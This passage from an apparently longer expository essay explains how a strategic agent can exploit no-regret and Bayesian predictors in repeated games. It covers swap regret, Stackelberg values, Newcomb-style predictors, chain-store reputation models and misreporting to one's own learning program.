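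People do sometimes teach each other, though, and the effect depends on what the teacher wants. According to Schipper, experiments by Camerer, Ho and Chong in 2002 and by Terracol and Vaksmann in 2009 suggest that teachers can move play away from equilibrium for their own benefit. Hyndman and colleagues found in 2012 that teaching sometimes helped players reach an equilibrium. A teacher with that aim doesn't need to deceive anyone, because at equilibrium each player predicts the other correctly and neither gains by doing something else.

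## What can be gained from a learner that limits its regret

The programs in the market game followed rules meant to describe how people learn, and people could exploit several of them. Computer scientists often choose learning rules instead for a guaranteed limit on how badly the learner can do against any opponent. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much an agent can gain from a learner with such a guarantee.

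In their model, the agent and the learner play the same game many times, choosing simultaneously in each round. The agent knows both players' payoffs and plans ahead, while the learner responds only to past rounds. The learner acts as a predictor even if it never states a forecast, because it uses the agent's record to choose an action that does well only if the agent behaves in certain ways.

### Regret and swap regret

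A stallholder decides each morning whether to sell umbrellas, newspapers or sunglasses. Umbrellas earn $10 on a rainy day and nothing on a sunny one. Sunglasses earn $5 on a sunny day and nothing on a rainy one. Newspapers earn $6 in any weather. Over ten days, she sold newspapers on the five rainy days and sunglasses on the five sunny ones, and earned $55.

Her regret is how much more she would have earned by selling the best single item every day. Selling newspapers every day would have earned her $60, so her regret is $5, or 50 cents a day.

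To calculate her swap regret, we can replace each item with a different one, as long as we make the same replacement on every day she sold that item. Selling umbrellas instead of newspapers would have earned her $20 more, and selling newspapers instead of sunglasses another $5, so her swap regret is $25. Swap regret is never smaller than regret, because replacing everything with a single item is one of the permitted swaps.

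A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round goes to zero as the game gets longer, whatever its opponent does. A no-swap-regret learner meets the same condition for swap regret.

A learner needs randomness to achieve either. An opponent who can work out the learner's next action can make that action earn 0 and every other action earn 1 (Hartline, 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*). The learner then earns nothing, although some fixed action would have earned 1 in at least half the rounds. Fictitious play, which always chooses the best reply to the whole record, fails for this reason.

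The best-known no-regret algorithm is exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights or Hedge. It gives each action a weight, raises the weight by a small percentage for each point the action would have earned, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. With *k* actions, payoffs between 0 and *h*, and *n* rounds, its average regret is at most

2*h* × √(ln *k* / *n*)

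With three actions and payoffs of at most 1, this is 0.21 for a game of 100 rounds and 0.021 for one of 10,000.

Regret measures how much better the learner would have done with other actions if the agent had made the same choices. It doesn't account for the fact that the agent might have chosen differently if the learner had, so a learner can have no regret and still have been manipulated.

### Securing the Stackelberg value

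Deng and colleagues proved that an agent can earn an average payoff as close as she likes to her Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, without knowing which algorithm it uses. In every round, she plays almost the same strategy that she would commit to openly. The learner then has the same best action in every round, and it builds up regret whenever it plays another.

The borrower's Stackelberg value of $3,000 came from repaying with probability 3/4, which makes the lender indifferent between lending and refusing. A no-regret lender could then refuse every time, so she has to repay slightly more often. If she repays with probability 0.76, he earns an average of $40 per loan, and each refusal adds $40 to his regret. If his total regret over 10,000 rounds stays below $40,000, he refuses fewer than 1,000 times. She earns an average of $2,960 on each loan he makes. Repaying even more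 often would get him to lend sooner but earn her less per loan.

The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no other action or mixture of actions does at least as well whatever the agent chooses. Without this assumption, the agent might be unable to make the reply she wants strictly better for the learner than the others.

### Learners that rely on averages

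An agent can sometimes get much more than her Stackelberg value against what Deng and colleagues call a mean-based learner. Such a learner almost never plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of another action. Exponential weights and several other common no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

The paper's example is a game in which the agent chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. The table lists the agent's payoff first. The 0.1 stands for a small positive number whose size depends on the learner's algorithm.

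| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The agent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which would give her 2. But if she commits to playing Bottom with probability above one half, the learner's best response is Mid, and she gets −2. If the probability is one half or less, she gets at most 0 whether the learner plays Left or Right. Her Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

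Suppose instead that the game lasts 1,000 rounds and she plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learner start with Left and then always play the action with the highest total, meaning the amount it would have earned if played in every round so far.

| Rounds | Agent plays | Learner plays | Final total for Left | Final total for Mid | Final total for Right | Agent earns |
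|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50 | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

In the first 500 rounds, the learner finds that Left yields a small gain and Mid a large loss. When the agent switches to Bottom, the learner starts to lose 1 a round from Left, but keeps playing it for 50 rounds, until the losses cancel Left's earlier gains. The learner then moves to Right, which yields 0. Mid would now yield 1 a round, but its total is still −450 and catches up with Right's only when the game ends.

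The agent earns an average of 0.9 a round from a game whose Stackelberg value is 0. If the 0.1 in the table were smaller, her average would be closer to 1. Exponential weights would move gradually between actions, so she would lose a little around each switch. In a long game this makes hardly any difference.

She deceives the learner in the last 450 rounds. She plays Bottom in every one of them, but Bottom's share of her record starts at 9 percent and reaches only half by the end.

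The learner finishes with a total of 0. Playing Mid or Right in every round would also have earned 0, so the learner has no regret. Its swap regret is 450, because it could have earned 1 more in each of the last 450 rounds by playing Mid instead of Right.

Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, showed how to calculate the most an agent could get from a no-regret learner. They search all possible long-run frequencies of the two sides' action pairs for the set that gives the agent the most without leaving the learner with regret. In this game, that maximum is about 1.05 a round, so the simple two-phase plan already gets most of it. The agent is certain to get the maximum only from a specially designed no-regret learner, and in some games an agent cannot get it from any mean-based learner.

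A shorter memory would have helped this learner, but it does not protect every learner. The best-response program in the market game remembered only one round and was still vulnerable to the four-round cycle.

### When the agent can get no more

Deng and colleagues proved that an agent playing against a no-swap-regret learner cannot earn more than her Stackelberg value on average in the long run. They sorted the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, the agent chose Top and Bottom with certain frequencies. If the learner has almost no swap regret, Right must have been close to the best response to those frequencies. The agent therefore earned about what she would have earned by openly committing to the same frequencies, which is at most her Stackelberg value. The same holds for the rounds where the learner played Left or Mid, so it holds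 for the whole game.

Hartline describes how such a learner escapes the two-phase plan. For each action, the learner keeps a separate tally of the rounds in which it played that action. When it moves to Right, it starts a new tally, which leaves out the losses that Mid would have made in the first half of the game. Mid is immediately ahead in this tally, so the learner soon switches to Mid, and the agent gets −2 a round.

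*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) notes that a predictor can get the same protection by making calibrated forecasts and choosing its best response to them. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, the agent plays Bottom in about 30 percent of the rounds when the predictor gave Bottom a 30 percent chance. The two-phase plan works only on a learner whose implied forecasts are badly calibrated. The result does not carry over directly to games where players' budgets must last for many rounds, such as advertising auctions.

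Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that learners need low swap regret to be safe in every game. If some sequence of payoffs leaves a learner with a swap regret of *R*, there is a game in which an agent can earn *R*/2 more in total than her Stackelberg value over all rounds. Learners with low swap regret exist, but they learn more slowly. With *N* actions, the known bound on swap regret is about √*N* times the bound on ordinary regret.

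The cap can also take a long time to have much effect. Hartline gives a game in which the learner loses a tiny amount by playing Left instead of Right, while the agent gains 1. If the learner loses 0.01 each time and plays Left in half the rounds, its average swap regret is only 0.005, but the agent averages 0.5 a round in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0.

In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, ordinary no-regret learning is enough to limit the agent to about her Stackelberg value. The learner earns almost as much as it would have earned from the best fixed reply to the overall frequencies of the agent's actions. The agent therefore gets about what she would get by committing to those frequencies, and no commitment gives her more than her Stackelberg value.

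Matching pennies is such a game if we count a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The player who won 75 percent of rounds against Shannon's machine could do so only because the machine had regret. It guessed right in 25 percent of rounds, but it would have been right in at least 50 percent if it had always guessed the side she chose more often.

An agent playing matching pennies against a no-regret learner can win only slightly more than half the rounds. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) showed that in many zero-sum games, an agent can get a small surplus from a learner that uses exponential weights by alternating between two strategies. In matching pennies, she plays heads, which makes the learner slightly more likely to choose heads, and then tails, which brings it back to even odds. If the learner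 is tuned for a game of 10,000 rounds, she wins about 50.1 percent of them.

Ordinary no-regret learning is also enough when the learner has only two actions. A learner choosing between Left and Right has three possible swaps: play Left throughout, play Right throughout, or exchange the two. The gain from the exchange is the sum of the gains from the other two, so if neither fixed action would have done much better, the exchange would not have either. The learner therefore has low swap regret, and the agent cannot exceed her Stackelberg value.

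### A Newcomb predictor rewarded for accuracy

In repeated Newcomb's problem, the predictor can either fill the opaque box or leave it empty. Suppose it earns 1 for each correct forecast and 0 for each mistake. The table gives the agent's payoff first.

| | Predictor fills the box | Predictor leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000, 1 | $0, 0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000, 0 | $1,000, 1 |

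The agent's Stackelberg value is again $1,000,500, which it gets by openly tossing a coin. The two-action result implies that no pattern of choices, however complicated, can earn more than this on average in the long run against a no-regret predictor. If the clear box holds $900,000, the limit is $1,450,000.

To average $1,000,600, she would have to take both boxes in at least 60 percent of rounds and find the opaque box full nearly every time. The predictor would then be right in only about 40 percent of rounds, whereas always forecasting two-boxing would have been right in 60 percent. That is a regret of 0.2 a round, which could not continue indefinitely with a no-regret predictor.

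The two-phase plan therefore brings no extra profit here. If a predictor forecasts whichever choice has been more common so far, the agent can take one box for 500 rounds and both boxes for the next 500. The opaque box stays full, and she averages $1,000,500 per round. She would get the same by alternating between the two choices against this predictor.

The limit holds only if the predictor keeps its regret low against every pattern of choices. A predictor that always fills the box does not do this, so an agent who always takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 a round. The agent must also choose without seeing the predictor's random draw, as she does when the box is opaque.

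The predictor must treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If it treated filling the box for a two-boxer as three times as bad as leaving it empty for a one-boxer, it would fill the box only when the chance of one-boxing was at least 75 percent, and her Stackelberg value would be $1,000,250. If it had a third option, such as putting in half the money, the two-action result would not apply, and it would need low swap regret to guarantee that she could not get more than her Stackelberg value.

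The stakes must also be the same in every round, because one wrong forecast hardly affects average accuracy, even if far more depends on it than on the others.

Finally, the predictor may take a long time to learn. Suppose it uses exponential weights, tuned for a million rounds. Even if the agent always takes one box, she can expect to find it empty about 830 times before the predictor is confident that she will take only one. Averaged over the million rounds, this costs her about $830 a round, more than the $500 that the best manipulation could add. If she randomised from the start, taking one box with probability 51 percent, the predictor would learn about 50 times more slowly, and the empty boxes would cost her about $42,000 a round. She should take one box every time until the predictor is confident, and only then start to randomise.

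### Hidden types and several learners

In many games, the learner has information that the agent lacks. For example, a seller who sets prices does not know how much the buyer values the item that day. Hartline reports a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues that a seller facing a mean-based buyer can capture, as revenue, almost everything the buyer would gain from trading.

Mansour and colleagues studied such games, in which the learner privately learns its type at the start of each round. They found simple games in which an agent can earn far more than her Stackelberg value even if the learner runs a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type. They defined a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, which is based on the learner's whole plan for what to do as each type, and proved that keeping it low restores the cap. Their method for keeping it low becomes slow when there are many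 types, because it tracks every possible plan. With three actions and ten types, there are 59,049 plans.

An agent who faces several learners at once may be unable to secure even her Stackelberg value. In an example from D'Andrea's *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (2022), two learners each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two outcomes. The agent has no choice to make, and earns 1 from one outcome and 0 from the other. The learners may settle on the outcome that gives her 0, and neither would have any regret.

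The Stackelberg value of 1 may be too optimistic, since it depends on the learners coordinating in her favour. In a second example, D'Andrea instead uses the value she could expect if the learners always chose the equilibrium that is worst for her, which is 0. The learners then repeat a three-round cycle that gives her payoffs of 0, 0 and −1. She can secure only a lower value, one that allows for correlation between the learners' actions, as in this cycle.

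A group of learners is also harder to protect from manipulation than a single learner. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers who use pricing algorithms on an online marketplace. Even if every seller uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, the marketplace's owner may gain by changing strategy over time. The sellers could prevent this by drawing their random choices from a shared private source, but competitors may not trust each other or be allowed to share information.

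Collina and colleagues designed algorithms that protect the sellers without shared randomness if every seller uses them. The algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, which can take impractically long in large games. They also proved that no fast algorithms can give the same protection in all games, unless a widely held assumption about computational complexity is false.

### The difficulty of finding the best plan

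Planning may also be computationally hard for the agent, because each choice affects all of the learner's later actions. Assos and colleagues showed that no efficient method can come arbitrarily close to the best plan against fictitious play in every game, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their result concerned the difference between earning 1 in every round and earning it in all but one, so it left open whether an agent could efficiently find a plan that was nearly as good. It also concerned fictitious play, which is not a no-regret algorithm.

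Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) removed both limitations in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*. They turned a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game against exponential weights, so that a nearly optimal plan for the game would give a nearly optimal route. Unless P = NP, any efficient method falls short of the best plan in some games by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extended this result to a broad class of mean-based learners and to agents who may randomise. But they found that an agent can efficiently come close to the best plan in zero-sum games.

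The difficulty of finding the best plan does not reliably protect a learner. The proofs concern specially constructed games in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, and an agent can profit without finding the best plan. The two-phase plan in the three-action game requires no computation.

### Misreporting to one's own learner

A no-swap-regret learner is safe from this kind of manipulation, but the agent can still get her Stackelberg value against it, and the learner's owner might do better by committing to a strategy first. Brown and colleagues found that when two players both use no-swap-regret learners, in almost every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, at least one of them would earn significantly more by switching to her Stackelberg strategy.

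She may be able to do this without giving up her learner. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who tell a learning program their goals and let it play for them, as advertisers do in online auctions. In one example, the first user's true payoffs are as follows.

| | Other program plays Left | Other program plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Her program plays Top | 1 | 3 |
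| Her program plays Bottom | 2 | 4 |

Bottom is always better for her by 1. The other program's best response to Bottom is Left, so if she reports her payoffs truthfully, the programs end up playing Bottom and Left, and she gets 2.

Suppose she tells her program that her payoff from Top and Left is 5 instead of 1. In the long run, her program plays Top half the time, and the other program plays Left only a quarter of the time. Her true average payoff is 3. If she reports ever larger numbers, that average approaches 3.5, which is her Stackelberg value. Her lie does not deceive the other program, which learns how often her program really plays Top.

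The other user may then misport too. In this game, both can still end up better off than if they had told the truth, but in a market like the one in the experiments, both lose. Each firm's true cost is 0.50 a unit. If one firm tells its program that the cost is 0.375, the program produces more, the rival's program cuts back, and the first firm's profit rises by 12.5 percent. If both firms misreport in their own best interest, each claims a cost of 0.40 and earns 28 percent less than if both had told the truth.

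## Reputation with a Bayesian predictor

A no-regret learner's guarantees hold for any agent. A Bayesian predictor instead starts with a probability for each disposition the agent might have, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes more of the agent's choices. The probability it currently assigns to a disposition, such as always taking one box, is the agent's reputation for that disposition. Economists developed the theory of such predictors to solve a puzzle about a chain of shops.

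### The chain-store game

The economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store with branches in many towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the store either starts a price war or shares the market. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) uses the payoffs in the table for each town, where *a* is more than 1 and *b* is between 0 and 1.

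| | Rival earns | Store earns |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | *a* |
| Rival enters, store shares | *b* | 0 |
| Rival enters, store fights | *b* − 1 | −1 |

Each rival is a predictor. It forecasts whether the store would fight, and enters if it puts the probability of a fight below *b*.

Selten showed that the seemingly obvious strategy of fighting the first few rivals to frighten off the rest fails if everyone knows the payoffs and reasons correctly. The argument is the same backward induction that leaves the box empty in a Newcomb game with a known last round. The store will share in the last town because it has no later rivals to frighten, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Every rival therefore enters, and the store earns nothing in any town. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out how strange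 it is that even a rival that has watched the store fight every earlier entrant still expects it to share. The rival was certain of this from the start, so no evidence can change its forecast.

### A small doubt

In Kreps and Wilson's model, the rivals have a reason to look at the store's record because they think there is a small probability that the store is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than share even in a single town. A strong store always fights, so economists call it a committed type. A weak store has the payoffs in the table.

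Suppose *b* is 1/2 and the rivals start with a 10 percent probability that the store is strong. In equilibrium, a rival with *n* towns left, counting its own, stays out if the store's reputation for being strong is above *b*ⁿ. Ten percent is more than 1/16 but less than 1/8, so every rival stays out until only three towns remain. With 100 towns, a weak store can expect to earn 97*a*. If the rivals had been certain that it was weak, it would have earned 0.

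When the third-last rival enters, a weak store fights with probability 1/3, so the rival expects a fight with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3, or 40 percent. If the store fights, its reputation rises to 0.1/0.4, or 25 percent, which leaves the next rival indifferent between entering and staying out. If that rival enters and the store fights again, its reputation rises to 50 percent. In the last town, a weak store always shares. If it shares earlier, the remaining rivals know it is weak and all enter.

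The weak store has to choose at random whether to fight in these last towns. If weak stores always fought the third-last rival, the next rival would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, so weak stores would have no reason to fight. If they never fought, a fight would convince everyone that the store was strong, so every weak store would want to fight.

The first 97 rivals stay out without being deceived. They think the store is probably weak, but they correctly expect that even a weak store would fight to protect its reputation with so many towns ahead of it. Since nobody enters, the store never has to fight in any of these towns. A probability of strength much smaller than 10 percent deters rivals almost as well. If they think there is one chance in a thousand that the store is strong, they stay out whenever there are more than ten towns to go.

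In Milgrom and Roberts's version, the store always earns more by sharing a single market, but the rivals suspect that it may be following a simple rule, either to fight everyone or to share with everyone. They note that past behaviour would be irrelevant to forecasting what the store does next if the rivals had no such suspicion. Because they do, the store fights early entrants and becomes willing to share only as the end of the game approaches. Milgrom also told Kreps and Wilson that even if each rival knows the store is weak, the store may still fight to impress the others, provided each is unsure whether the others know.

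The store must care enough about the future. If *a* is 2 and a weak store values a payoff in the next town less than a third as much as the same payoff now, it shares with the first rival that enters.

The same reasoning helps an agent in a 100-round Newcomb game against a predictor that fills the box when it predicts one-boxing with a probability above 50 percent. If the predictor starts with a 1 percent probability that she is a committed one-boxer, it fills the box for the first 94 rounds as long as she keeps taking one box.

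### The limit on surprise

When *b* is 1/2, a rival enters only if it thinks a fight is no more likely than sharing. If the store then fights, its reputation at least doubles. A reputation that starts at 1 percent can double at most six times, because a seventh doubling would take it past 100 percent. A similar limit applies to any predictor that uses Bayes' rule, in any game.

Suppose the predictor in repeated Newcomb's problem gives a prior probability of *μ* to the disposition to always take one box. An agent with that disposition is certain to produce a record of nothing but one-boxing, so the predictor must give such a record a probability of at least *μ*. (If a disposition produces a record only with some probability, the predictor must give the record at least *μ* times that probability.) The probability of the whole record is also the product of the probabilities *q* that the predictor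 gave to one-boxing just before each round:

*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ ≥ *μ*

Every round in which *q* was one half or less cuts the product at least in half. If there have been *k* such rounds, then

(1/2)ᵏ ≥ *μ*, so *k* ≤ log₂(1/*μ*)

With *μ* at 1 percent, *k* is at most six, because 2⁶ is 64, which is below 100, and 2⁷ is 128, which is above it. An agent that always takes one box will find the box empty no more than six times, however long the game lasts. These rounds may come at any point in the game. With a prior of one in a thousand the limit is nine, and with one in a million it is 19. How the predictor divides the rest of its probability does not affect the limit.

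A no-regret predictor using exponential weights, tuned for a million rounds, left the box empty about 830 times for the same agent. The Bayesian predictor learns faster because its prior included the agent's actual disposition.

### What the agent can secure

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, used a limit of this kind to prove a lower bound on the agent's payoff. They considered the single action to which the agent would most like to commit openly. If the predictor gives any positive probability to an agent that always takes that action, then a sufficiently patient agent earns nearly as much as the commitment would bring, or more, in every Nash equilibrium. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (2016) explains that the core of the proof is that an agent who imitates a committed type forever can surprise a Bayesian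 predictor only finitely many times.

In repeated Newcomb's problem, an uncommitted agent can always imitate a committed one-boxer. In the worst case, she finds the box empty in the first six rounds and full in every later round. If each round matters to her 1 percent less than the one before, her weighted average payoff is $1,000,000 × 0.99⁶, or about $941,000. If it matters 0.1 percent less, the average is about $994,000. She may do better with another plan, but she gets at least this much in every equilibrium.

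In theory, an agent can count on much less if the predictor has no doubt about her motives. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, illustrate this with a firm that chooses between high and low effort while each customer chooses between a customised and a standard product. With high effort, the firm earns 2 if the customer chooses the customised product and 0 if the customer chooses the standard one. With low effort, it earns 3 and 1 respectively. These payoffs rank in the same order as those in Newcomb's problem. If customers are certain that the firm only wants profit, a patient firm may earn anything from 1 to 2 in equilibrium, because its past effort is no evidence about its future effort. If customers see even a small probability that the firm always makes a high effort, a sufficiently patient firm can count on nearly 2.

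If an agent imitates a committed type forever, the predictor forms a false belief about why she takes one box but correctly predicts what she will do. By the definitions used so far, she manipulates the predictor without deceiving it.

The guarantee depends on the predictor seeing what the agent does regardless of its forecast. A lender who refuses a loan learns nothing about whether the borrower would have repaid. Suppose he thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the borrower always repays, and otherwise expects her to default. He refuses the first loan, so his opinion doesn't change, and he refuses every later loan. Mailath and Samuelson describe a purchase game with this structure. In one equilibrium, customers never buy and the firm earns nothing, even though customers think it may be committed to high effort. The borrower needs another way to produce evidence, such as repaying small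 loans, but this helps only if the lender thinks that people who repay small loans are more likely to repay large ones.

The guarantee also assumes that predictors care only about the current round. Kreps and Wilson considered a single rival that faces the store repeatedly and may be tough enough to enter even when it expects a fight. Each side then has a reputation to protect, and both may lose money in a long price war, each hoping the other will give in first.

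### Imitating someone who chooses at random

Against a predictor that aims only for accuracy, the agent's Stackelberg value is $1,000,500, slightly more than she gets by always taking one box. To get close to this value, she would have to imitate a type that takes one box just over half the time. Such a type is harder to recognise, because no single choice rules out the alternatives.

Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, covered these cases with relative entropy, a measure of how badly a forecast fits the true probabilities. If *p*(*x*) is the true probability of each outcome *x* and *q*(*x*) is the forecast, the relative entropy is

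*d*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))

The relative entropy *d* is zero when the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise. If the predictor assigns a prior of *μ* to the disposition that the agent follows, the expected values of *d* over all rounds add up to at most ln(1/*μ*). For a prior of 1 percent, this limit is 4.6. When the agent always takes one box, each forecast of 50 percent adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the total, so the predictor can make at most six such forecasts.

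If the type takes one box two-thirds of the time, a 50 percent forecast has a relative entropy of only about 0.057, so the predictor can make an average of 81 such forecasts before using up the total. Observation errors have a similar effect. If the predictor sees only a signal that matches the agent's choice two-thirds of the time, an agent who always takes one box looks the same as one who does so two-thirds of the time and is observed without error.

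The table shows the largest expected number of rounds in which a predictor with a 1 percent prior could still consider one-boxing no more likely than two-boxing.

| Type that the agent imitates | Choices seen exactly | Signal right two times in three |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | 6 | 81 |
| Takes one box two-thirds of the time | 81 | about 744 |

For a type that takes one box 51 percent of the time, the limit is about 23,000 rounds even when the predictor sees every choice. Once the predictor is convinced, imitating this type earns the agent $490 more per round than always taking one box. In the worst case, she would need about 47 million rounds to recover what she lost to empty boxes.

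Mailath and Samuelson state the full result, which requires that the predictor give some probability to a rich enough set of randomising types and be able to distinguish them using what it observes. Under these conditions, the payoff that an agent can secure approaches her Stackelberg value as she becomes more patient. Levine and Fudenberg had proved the version for random strategies and imperfect observation in 1992, using more difficult mathematics.

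### Betrayal

The limit on surprise protects the agent from a predictor that is slow to trust her. It also limits how often she can betray a predictor that already trusts her, but only if the predictor has considered the kind of betrayal she plans.

Suppose a predictor starts with a 50 percent probability that the agent will always take one box. It spreads the other 50 percent evenly over 1,000 dispositions, each of which takes one box until a different round and both boxes from then on. After 500 rounds of one-boxing, the predictor still gives a substantial probability to the agent switching at some point, but only 0.07 percent to her switching in the next round. It therefore fills the opaque box, and if she takes both boxes, she gets $1,001,000. Only one of the dispositions fits the new record, so from then on the predictor is certain that she will take both boxes, and it leaves the opaque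 box empty.

An agent who returns to one-boxing and later betrays the predictor again has a different disposition, to which the predictor assigns a separate prior. If the predictor assigned a prior of 1 percent to the disposition to take both boxes every fiftieth round, an agent with that disposition can surprise it at most six times, after which the predictor expects each betrayal.

She does better with dates that follow no pattern. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten rounds out of 1,000. If the predictor spreads a prior of 1 percent evenly over all of them, the limit for any one set of dates is 84 surprises. She needs only ten, so the limit allows all ten betrayals to succeed. To prepare for more kinds of betrayal, a predictor must give each one less probability, which raises the number of times each could surprise it.

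A predictor can't use an agent's record to detect a betrayal planned for a key round, one whose stakes are much higher than those of the others. As with the two borrowers, honest and dishonest agents have identical records until then. If the predictor initially assigns equal probability to the two, it will still do so after a thousand honest rounds. It has to rely on a sensible prior based on other evidence, such as how other agents have behaved when the stakes were high.

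### Dispositions that the predictor left out

If the predictor's prior *μ* on a disposition is zero, log₂(1/*μ*) is infinite, so there is no limit on how often that disposition can surprise the predictor.

Suppose the predictor assumes that the agent takes one box with some fixed probability in every round, and at first considers all values of that probability equally likely. After *m* one-boxings in *n* rounds, Bayes' rule then gives a probability of (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the agent will one-box in the next round. If the agent alternates between one box and two, starting with one, the forecasts run 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. A predictor that fills the box whenever the forecast is at least 1/2 will fill it every round, and the agent will average $1,000,500 a round. The predictor applies Bayes' rule correctly but, like the majority predictor, never detects the pattern.

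A predictor cannot avoid this by giving every possible disposition a positive prior probability. In an endless game, there are too many dispositions for that. In a game of 100 rounds, it could spread its prior evenly over all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of choices, but the limit on surprises would then be 100, one for every round. Such a predictor would forecast 50 percent every time and never learn.

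### When the predictor cannot see clearly

Imperfect observation makes a reputation slower to build, as the table of limits shows, and impossible to keep forever. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) studied an uncommitted agent whom the predictors might take for a committed one. They assumed that every signal can follow any action, that enough signals would reveal how often the agent takes each action, and that the committed agent's behaviour would not be an equilibrium in a single round. The last condition holds for one-boxing, since taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more. They proved that in every Nash equilibrium, the predictors' probability that the uncommitted agent is committed eventually falls to zero.

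Suppose the signal is right two times in three, and the predictor is 99 percent sure the agent is committed to one-boxing. It thinks an uncommitted agent would take one box half the time. A signal of two-boxing then has a probability of 1/3 if she is committed and 1/2 if she is not. Such a signal lowers her reputation only to 98.5 percent, so the predictor still fills the box. If the predictor could see her choices exactly, taking both boxes once would reduce her reputation to zero.

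A single lapse therefore does her almost no harm, and she has a reason to take both boxes now and then. But if she takes one box only half the time, her reputation will typically fall from 99 to 50 percent in about 78 rounds. She could prevent this by always taking one box, but the predictors know that she has no reason to do so. If they expected an uncommitted agent to behave exactly like a committed one, they would ignore the signals, and she would take both boxes.

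This is compatible with the payoff that Levine and Fudenberg guaranteed, because the two results concern different stretches of the game. For any given prior, a patient enough agent keeps a good reputation for so long that later rounds hardly affect her average payoff, measured from the start. Cripps and colleagues instead keep her patience fixed and ask what happens in the very long run, after her reputation has become too small to protect her. Predictors who arrive late get no benefit from the early rounds and face an agent who behaves as if nobody had ever thought her committed.

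Noise also limits what the agent can earn without a reputation. Cripps and colleagues give an example with the same payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1. If the signal is right nine times in ten, a patient agent whom everyone knows to be uncommitted can earn at most 1.875 a round, because the predictors must sometimes punish her for bad signals that she did not cause. If the predictors instead think there is a small chance that she is committed, a patient enough agent earns nearly 2 or more in every equilibrium, so for a time their doubt lets her earn more than she could without it.

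When the predictors see every choice, a reputation for always taking one box can last forever, because the first lapse would destroy it. A reputation for choosing at random still cannot last forever, because the same theorem applies. A committed type that takes one box three-quarters of the time will sometimes take both, so two-boxing once does not rule out that the agent is that type.

Cripps and colleagues concluded that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing uncertainty about the agent's type. For example, if a firm may change hands without its customers noticing, they can never be sure of its type, so the current owner always has a reason to build or protect its reputation.

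### Short records

Old evidence also disappears if the predictor sees only the most recent part of the record. In 2014, Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz found that agents in this case build up trust and exploit it in cycles.

Suppose the borrower earns $200 by repaying a small loan, $2,000 by repaying a large one and $6,000 by defaulting on a large one. Each lender sees only her last two loans, and offers a large loan if she repaid both and a small one otherwise. If she defaults on every large loan and repays every small one, each cycle of three loans earns her $6,400, an average of $2,133 a loan, compared with $2,000 a loan if she always repaid. If lenders could see her last three loans, the cycle would take four loans and average only $1,650, so she would do better to always repay.

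The lenders may know all this and still lend. Suppose slightly more than half of all borrowers always repay, and the rest follow the cycle. A cycling borrower has a clean record a third of the time, so just over 75 percent of borrowers with clean records always repay, and a large loan to one of them is worth making. A lender who sees a recent default knows the borrower is following the cycle, but he can safely make her a small loan because she must repay it to get the next large one. Even when her record is clean, her reputation never rises much above 75 percent, however many times she has repaid over her lifetime.

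Predictors with little direct evidence about an agent may look at what other predictors did. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) shows that this can prevent patient agents, who should gain most from a reputation, from benefiting from one. As the agent becomes more patient, earlier predictors' choices become less informative, so later predictors learn more slowly and she takes longer to build a reputation. In an equilibrium the paper constructs, this delay cancels everything she would have gained from her reputation.

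### Agents with nobody to imitate

The results so far all rely on the possibility of a type that acts one way whatever the consequences. A lender might reasonably doubt that any borrower is like that. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) does without this type. In its model, a patient seller wants the trust of a series of buyers. Every possible type of seller would gain something by betraying them, and only the seller knows how much. Pei worked out the highest payoff that each type can get in equilibrium. If the seller is patient enough, this payoff depends on the smallest gain from betrayal that the buyers initially consider possible, but not on how likely they think it is.

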